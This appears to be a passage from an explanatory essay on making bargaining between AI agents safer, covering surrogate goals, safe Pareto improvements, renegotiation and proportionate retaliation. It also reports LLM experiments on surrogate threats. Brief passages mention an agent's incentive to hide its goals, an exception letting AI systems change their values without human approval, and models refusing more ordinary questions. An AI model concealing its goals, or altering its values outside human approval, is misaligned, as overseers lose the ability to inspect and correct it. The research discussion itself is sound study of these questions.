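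The new threat should also be about as attractive to make as the old one. If burning money were cheaper for Alice than running ads, she would make more threats, and if it were more expensive, she would go back to the ads. Baumann worries that threateners may punish agents for adopting policies that make threats less attractive, including a commitment never to give in. He suggests adopting a surrogate goal first, so that the punishment also targets something harmless.

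### Hidden costs and doubtful goals

Bob may not know how much Alice stands to lose from each threat she could make. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (Baumann) describes this as one of the two main obstacles. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models a threatener who alone knows her potential losses, such as damage to her reputation.

For example, suppose some of Bob's rivals own newspapers and can run the ads for $60. They will ignore the surrogate goal because the ads are cheaper than burning $100. Bob could tell his agent to treat burning $60 as seriously as the original threat, and everyone would then prefer to burn money. But ordinary rivals would then risk only $60 instead of $100. If the agent gives in 60 percent of the time, demands become profitable at $40 instead of about $67, so Bob will face more small demands. The more uncertain he is about his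 rivals' costs, the more he has to concede to redirect their threats.

The other obstacle is persuading people that the agent really has the surrogate goal. An extortionist who thinks it is a trick will threaten the original goal, which leaves the agent about as vulnerable as before. Observers judge an agent's goals partly by its actions, and an agent that never spends anything to prevent platinum spheres doesn't seem to care about them. Yet spending money to prevent them would waste its owner's resources. Once the agent has the goal, it also has a reason to hide it, since nobody can threaten a goal they don't know about. Baumann hopes developers can avoid this conflict by building AI systems whose goals others can inspect.

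### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalized the idea to disputes in which both sides change how they bargain. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every party at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained, so the parties don't have to agree on what would have happened.

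In one example, two countries both want a desert with newly discovered oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and send troops. If both countries send troops, they fight a war. The countries can instead tell their commissions to make demands without sending troops, but to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choices with the same apparent payoffs, so they should behave as they would have with armies.

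| What the commissions do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions act on without armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If each commission would have made the demand a quarter of the time, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If both were certain to make it, each country's payoff rises from −3 to 1. Neither country needs to know which case it is in. But each must make its instructions depend on the other's, since otherwise one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbor.

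This example works because the countries had an unarmed option they would normally never use. The usual version of Chicken has no such option. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that in games of this kind, most earlier forms of commitment can't produce an improvement that keeps the original structure, but payments sometimes can.

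In one of their schemes, the drivers in a game of Chicken sell a security to an outsider. A crash gives each driver −9, and every other outcome gives the two a combined payoff of 6. The drivers first play a mock game on paper. If both choose to go straight, they don't actually do it. Instead, they collect their combined 6 and pay 24 to whoever holds the security, which leaves each of them with −9, as if they had crashed. Otherwise the security pays nothing. An outsider who thinks each driver will go straight a sixth of the time should pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for the security. The drivers keep this money whatever happens, and because they still lose as much as before if both choose to go straight, they have no new reason to be aggressive.

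For the scheme to work, the outsider must have no influence over the drivers, and the drivers must sell the security before making other commitments, since they could otherwise raise its price by making a clash more likely. The drivers must also be able to pay. No government could pay a sum that hurt it as much as a nuclear war would, so the method seems better suited to commercial disputes.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine options per player. Payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable, but also tended to make it harder to choose among them, since each side could propose the one that gave it more of the gains. Two stubborn agents could agree that they need a harmless substitute for fighting and still fail to agree on which one to use.

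### Testing surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tested whether models would treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios, which the researchers checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumors about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In another version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The models were supposed to ignore a third kind of threat, which was pointless, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

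The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught a model to answer both kinds of threat alike.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a decision in a fresh conversation.
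- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

When the model decides whether to give in, the three-step procedure gives it no indication that the original threat was harmless. With that information, the model might be less likely to give in, and extortionists would then have a reason to return to real threats.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 answers and compared how often the model gave in to the money-burning threat with how often it originally gave in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning matched the original behavior best, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across models. With the three-step procedure, however, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

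The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but no one made a threat, to test whether the models would become more protective of banknotes there too. The procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when models could reason first and by more than 10 when they could not, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores stayed about the same.

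These are encouraging results for a first attempt, but the models are old. The experiments used a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned in April 2024 and models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models may follow the instructions better, or may be more likely to identify a threat to burn money as harmless and dismiss it.

In early trials, some models tended never to give in to any threat, which would have made treating both kinds alike trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. So the researchers added detailed instructions to produce more varied and sensible behavior. Nobody played the extortionist, so the results show that a model can treat the two kinds of threat alike, but not that an extortionist would believe the model does this and switch to the harmless kind.

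Real disputes would be harder to translate. If Alice ran the ads, Bob's agent might pay for a positive campaign in reply, but there is no obvious equivalent if she burns $100. Threats that involve other people raise the same problem.

### Would both sides agree to this?

A surrogate goal tempts Bob to refuse more often, because refusing no longer hurts him. If he told his agent to refuse 90 percent of the time, Alice's average would fall from $560 to $10, and she would have good reason to ignore the surrogate goal and threaten the ads again. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares Bob's temptation to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The Center argues in its 2026 research agenda that others will accept a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so doesn't lead to higher demands.

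The Center considers two ways to state that condition. The first requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. The second requires it to make the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, it might demand 60 percent from everyone because it expects most conflicts to be harmless, but it would have demanded only 50 percent if it had expected real ones. The Center hasn't settled which test is necessary.

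The order of decisions may therefore matter. If Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal and then lets it choose how firmly to bargain, the agent has no reason to become reckless, because it will care about the money Alice might burn. But if Bob chooses the bargaining policy himself, knowing the threats will be harmless to him, he has a strong incentive to choose a tough one.

The Center also worries that people or AI systems will make commitments that rule out safe improvements before anyone has considered those improvements. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, as a precaution. If a war between AI systems then killed the people who could approve a surrogate goal, the surviving systems could not adopt one. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consulting a human is impossible. It also plans to test whether current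 models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives.

A blanket policy against extortion could commit an agent to retaliate in every case, which would prevent it from agreeing to let a mock fight stand in for a real one. If its designers want to allow such agreements, they need to write an exception into the policy before making it binding.

### Commitments with conditions

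A more modest change is to limit when a commitment applies. The furniture chain could tell its agent to refuse surcharges unless the contract allows them, and to cancel orders only if the port was open. These exceptions would have prevented two of the failures described at the start. They weaken deterrence very little as long as suppliers can't easily create the facts that trigger them. An exception for port closures is therefore safer than one for suppliers with a grievance, because a grievance is much easier to invent.

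An exception for stubborn opponents does much more harm. If two agents each demand $60 out of $100 and only one of them will back down, the other gets its $60. So each agent has a reason to stay firm, as with the conditional promises discussed earlier, and they are back to playing Chicken.

An agent can avoid some of this by responding to the other side's policy as well as its demand. For instance, it could promise to cooperate with anyone who has made the same promise. Both sides must then be able to inspect each other's policies. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that such transparency may also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied safe improvements based on promises that are easier to check after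 the fact than in advance. They found that, in some settings, even deciding whether such an improvement exists is computationally hard.

### Renegotiating after a clash

Two agents can keep their demands but agree on what to do if those demands turn out to be incompatible. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé call this renegotiation. Each agent bargains as it otherwise would. If this leads to conflict and both agents have a renegotiation step, each proposes outcomes that would be better for both, and they adopt one they both proposed. If either agent lacks this step, the original outcome stands. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests building the step as a separate layer of software around the agent's ordinary demands, which could make it easier for others to check.

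Suppose the lamp maker demands its extra $40,000, the chain's agent refuses, and neither can back down. They could renegotiate, agreeing to ship the lamps and let an arbitrator decide who gets the disputed $40,000. Both would prefer this to losing the deal. But if the lamp maker has a 30 percent chance of persuading the arbitrator, a baseless demand now earns it $12,000 on average, so it will make more of them.

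DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each side accept only fallback outcomes that leave the other no better off than if it had given in completely. Here, the chain could pay the full price including the surcharge, and the lamp maker could receive the old price, with the extra $40,000 going to someone neither of them cares about. Each ends up where it would have been if it had conceded, and together they lose $40,000 instead of the whole deal.

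Even this weakens deterrence. Before, the lamp maker risked losing a sale by making an excessive demand. Now it gets at least the old price, so it has nothing to lose by trying, while each attempt may cost the chain $40,000. The chain could make the fallback slightly worse for the lamp maker, for example by holding back another $1,000. It could also offer the fallback only to suppliers who would have made the same demand without it. The theory assumes that agents can verify this kind of fact about each other, which is one of the assumptions the Center says it wants to relax. For a company dealing with an ordinary supplier, a small penalty is much easier to arrange.

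### Checking before retaliating

Those who follow the retaliation rule can guard against false alarms by investigating first. How much this weakens deterrence depends on how good the investigation is and how long it takes.

Suppose 4 percent of the chain's shipments fail to arrive by accident. If the agent retaliates immediately whenever a shipment fails to arrive, a supplier who withholds one faces certain retaliation, while a supplier who sends it faces a 4 percent chance. Withholding raises the risk by 96 percentage points. Now suppose the agent first checks port and shipping records, and this check correctly flags 90 percent of deliberate cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of accidents as deliberate.

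| | Retaliates at once | Checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of retaliation if the supplier withholds | 100% | 90% |
| Chance of retaliation if the supplier ships | 4% | 0.2% |
| Extra risk from withholding | 96 points | 89.8 points |

Checking spares 19 out of 20 innocent suppliers and barely reduces the extra risk. Making the penalty about 7 percent larger would restore the original deterrent.

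Delay is a bigger problem if the agent might lose the ability to respond while it investigates. If there is a 30 percent chance that a dishonest supplier will disappear before the check is finished, the supplier's risk of retaliation falls from 90 percent to 63 percent. A government that fears losing its missiles in a first strike faces a much worse version of this problem, as the Soviet false alarm showed. Forces that can survive an attack make it safer to wait for better evidence. A company can get similar protection by holding a deposit, since the supplier can't escape the penalty by stalling.

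The agent also needs to set a deadline and a standard of proof for any investigation in advance. Otherwise the investigation can become an excuse for doing nothing, and others will learn to expect that. Dishonest suppliers may respond to a published standard by choosing harms that are hard to prove, such as sending every shipment a little late. The chain therefore needs other protections, such as an automatic discount for late shipments, whatever the cause.

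### Keeping retaliation in proportion

An agent can also limit how severely it retaliates. Suppose the chain mistakenly does $10,000 of harm to an innocent supplier, and each side then responds to every harm with one *k* times as large. If *k* is below 1, the total harm is $10,000/(1 − *k*).

| Size of each response | Total harm from one $10,000 mistake |
|---|---|
| 50% of the harm received | $20,000 |
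| 80% | $50,000 |
| 90% | $100,000 |
| 100% or more | No limit |

Exact retaliation keeps a feud going, as it did with tit-for-tat. Misperception can keep one going even when each side intends to return only 80 percent of the harm it suffers. If each side overestimates its losses by a quarter, it will actually return 100 percent. An agent that wants feuds to die out should therefore aim to return much less harm than it thinks it has suffered.

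Smaller responses leave some attacks profitable. If the chain returns only half the harm, a supplier that gains $6,000 by doing $10,000 of damage loses $5,000 to retaliation and still keeps $1,000. Uncertain responses deter even less, because a penalty that follows only half of all attacks must be twice as large to deter the same supplier. Proportionate retaliation therefore works best when the attacker gains much less than the victim loses, as when Alice spends $500 to do $10,000 of damage.

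Retaliation can also be too mild to deter anyone. The reader who proposed graded punishment in a comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers an agent that lets the other side keep no more than 49 percent but adds no further penalty. Someone who demands 70 percent then gets 49 at worst, the same as if he had asked for slightly too much, and gets 70 if his opponent gives in, so he might as well ask for 70. The commenter's own scheme adds a penalty that makes a large demand riskier than a small one.
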